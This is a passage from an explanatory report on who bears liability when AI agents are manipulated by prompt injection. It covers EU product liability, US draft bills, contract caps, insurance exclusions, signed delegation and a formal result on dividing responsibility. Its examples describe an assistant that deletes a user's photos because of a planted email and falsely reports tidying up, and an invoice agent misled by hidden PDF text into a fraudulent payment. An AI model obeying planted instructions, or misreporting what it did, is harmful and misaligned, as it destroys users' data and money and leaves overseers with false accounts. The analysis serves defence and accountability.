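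A private user might succeed with a product liability claim. Suppose a retired teacher has an AI assistant that manages her email and files. A planted email makes it delete her family photos, and the assistant reports that it has tidied the folder. The photos are non-professional data, so their destruction is covered. She still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but her only evidence is the assistant's report and the empty folder.

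Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as the trace of the run. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the trace is very long.

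Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
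| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Its duty to disclose also covers only evidence at its disposal, and the directive doesn't itself require anyone to keep traces. If the manufacturer deleted the trace after 30 days under its normal policy, it could argue that it has withheld nothing. The teacher would then have to rely on the last row of the table, and would need some other evidence that a defect was likely.

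She has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. This period therefore doesn't start while the failure stays hidden, but her right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

The attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes her. Prompt injection has been public knowledge for years, so the manufacturer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. A better defence is that the product wasn't defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. No agent resists every injection, so one successful attack may not prove a defect. An assistant that deletes hundreds of files because of a stranger's email, without asking for confirmation, would be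 harder to defend.

Both the model provider and the company that sold the assistant might be liable. The model provider can avoid liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product, such as a harness with no confirmation step. Operators don't become liable merely by using an agent, but a company counts as a manufacturer if it develops an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a product and puts it into service.

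Business victims have no equivalent help. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with similar disclosure rules for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. The wholesaler must rely on its contracts and national law.

### Proposals in the US Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers of the most capable models liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The €40,000 payment may not count as unintended, because the attacker intended it even though the developer didn't. The supplier is clearly a third party, but the wholesaler may not be, because it is the developer's customer.

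The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors' earlier announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties and emergency powers but not compensation for victims. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would lower the barriers for outsiders who want to take an AI developer to court.

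Other drafts differ in how much they would require of operators. The AI LEAD Act would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially modified or intentionally misused a system, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The wholesaler did neither. Stone's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer is available and solvent. The Trump America AI Act, by contrast, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Under that draft, the wholesaler could be liable for leaving out an obvious check.

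### Contract caps and insurance exclusions

Between businesses, the contract often matters more than any of these rules. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 generally limited liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. The same kind of cap applies however risky the agent's task is. If the wholesaler pays €300 a month for its model, such a cap limits its claim to €3,600, or 9% of the stolen payment, even if it proves that the provider was at fault.

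A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract, so the supplier can still sue the model provider if the supplier has its own legal ground. In the EU, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. The AI LEAD Act would bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, including terms between developers and deployers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also wants to void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses. Without such rules, a small operator may have to accept both a low cap and a promise to reimburse the provider for claims by outsiders.

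Insurance may not cover these losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. That exclusion could affect an accountant who runs an invoice agent for clients and faces a claim after a fraud.

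The wholesaler would more likely claim on its crime insurance, since general liability policies don't normally cover stolen money. Many crime policies cover fraud in which someone deceives an employee into making a payment. Here the fraudster deceived the assistant, and the manager then approved what it had prepared. The insurer could argue that nobody deceived an employee. If the policy required the wholesaler to confirm the new account by phone, the insurer could also argue that it failed to do so. Before giving an agent access to payments, an operator should therefore ask its insurer whether the policy also covers fraud that deceives an agent instead of an employee.

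### Deciding who is responsible beforehand

Many of these arguments become simpler if the operator records who gave the agent its authority. Each agent first needs its own identity and login, so that the wholesaler can block the assistant without locking out its staff. The identity must also be traceable to a person or company that can answer for the agent. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national system in China that links each agent to a verified legal person. Two public agencies each hold part of the information, so finding the owner requires a legal order against both.

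Signed delegation adds a record of the limits on the agent's authority. The wholesaler's finance director could digitally sign a statement that the assistant may pay existing suppliers up to €5,000 each until 31 December and may not change bank details. The assistant sends this statement with each payment request, and the payment service checks the signature, amount and expiry date before it pays. It rejects a request for €40,000, however convincing the planted text was. If the assistant passes work to a second agent, that agent's authority must stay within the assistant's limits.

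These limits have to cover the values in a call as well as the choice of tool. An audit that Shah and Kathrotia cite found that three agent frameworks controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values in each call by default. Such a framework would let an agent with access to a payment tool pay any amount to anyone.

A fraudster who asks for €4,900 would still get past the amount limit. The delegation would then show that the finance director authorised payments of this size. That is useful evidence about the wholesaler's precautions, but it doesn't explain how the fraud happened. Nian and colleagues make the same distinction between who has permission to act and who caused an outcome. When one agent hands a task to another, both may have valid permission, but a log of only the last call doesn't identify who started the task.

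An agent's named owner decides what it may do and responds when something goes wrong. Naming an owner helps little unless that person can switch the agent off, has time to review its alarms, and can refuse a colleague who wants to give it more access. If the classifier flags a PDF at 6 p.m. and a batch of payments is due at 7, the owner or a deputy must be able to hold the batch.

Finally, whoever proposes a risky action shouldn't approve it. Companies already apply this rule to staff, so no single employee can both add a supplier and pay it. At the wholesaler, the assistant proposes the change of bank details and a person approves it. A second agent that reads the same PDF is a poor substitute for that person, since the hidden text could mislead both agents.

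### When an approver can't see the risk

Approval can also protect a company at the expense of an employee. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The finance manager could easily become one. Suppose the approval screen showed "19 payments, no exceptions", and the manager had to clear it between two meetings. The click would be recorded as the manager's approval of the batch, even though the manager had no way to recognise the fraud.

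A fair test is whether a careful person, with the same screen and the same amount of time, would have had a reason to refuse. A better screen would show this:

- Old account ending 4417, new account ending 9032
- Changed today by the invoice assistant
- Source: attachment to an email from outside the company
- No phone confirmation

The harness should produce this screen from its own records rather than from the assistant's description. The manager also needs time to review each action. Approving all 340 tool calls in a run at 15 seconds each would take 85 minutes, so approval works better for a few rare actions, such as the first payment to a new account.

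If the manager saw the better screen and approved without phoning the supplier, the case for holding the manager responsible is much stronger. The wholesaler should therefore keep a copy of the screen the manager saw. That copy may also protect the manager by showing that the original screen had no warning.

### A formal limit on dividing responsibility

Shah and Kathrotia cite a mathematical result on whether a fair division of responsibility is always possible. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, study groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and set four requirements for dividing responsibility among them:

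| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those whose actions affected the outcome bear responsibility |
| Foreseeability | Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could predict the outcome |
| Non-vacuity | At least one member bears more than a trivial share |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 100% |

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how much of what it believes can't be inferred from the supervisor's beliefs. Λ is the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in a feedback loop that includes a person.

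The proof concerns outcomes that only the members of the loop can affect. The researchers show that each member can foresee such an outcome with a probability of at most 1 − Λ, because everyone's prediction depends partly on an agent they can't fully predict. With n members, the shares can add up to at most n(1 − Λ). A complete division is therefore impossible when:

Λ > 1 − 1/n

Suppose the wholesaler's assistant proposes payments and revises them after the manager comments. The two form a loop of two, so the threshold is 0.5. If their autonomy numbers are 0.8 and 0.7, Λ is 0.56, which exceeds the threshold. Each can then bear at most 44% of the responsibility, leaving 12% that nobody can bear. In a loop of three, the threshold rises to about 0.67.

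The model lets AI agents bear a share of the responsibility, but no court can collect damages from the assistant. If only the manager's share counts, at least 56% of the responsibility is unassigned, and some is unassigned at any level of autonomy above zero.

Better logs don't change the result unless they also make the agent more predictable, which lowers its measured autonomy. The proof assumes that each agent's behaviour is, at least approximately, a mixture of what its supervisor wants and a policy of its own, that the feedback settles into a single stable result, and that the connections among the group's members stay fixed. It also assumes that an agent has some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if it can affect it. Tests of the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups confirmed that the model is consistent, but not that it describes any deployed system.

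The theorem also doesn't apply without a feedback loop. A clerk who gives an instruction in the morning and reads a summary at noon isn't in a loop, as long as the assistant doesn't adjust to the clerk's response during the run. An approval step that allows revisions creates a loop, so the researchers suggest preventing agents from adapting to reviewers' responses within the same decision.

Another reason the theorem fits the poisoned invoice poorly is that an attacker outside the loop affected the outcome and could foresee it very well. The attacker could therefore bear most of the responsibility under all four requirements. Getting the money back is still difficult, and the theorem doesn't address that.

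The law also doesn't need to meet all four requirements. A court can hold each of several companies liable for the whole loss and leave them to divide it among themselves, and a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect it didn't foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability as a precedent for sharing responsibility when individual shares don't add up to the whole.

They also describe a less attractive way to reach 100% without reducing the agent's autonomy. An organisation can assign responsibility to a named human overseer, even if that person could neither affect nor foresee the outcome. At the wholesaler, that would be the manager who saw "19 payments, no exceptions" and clicked "approve".
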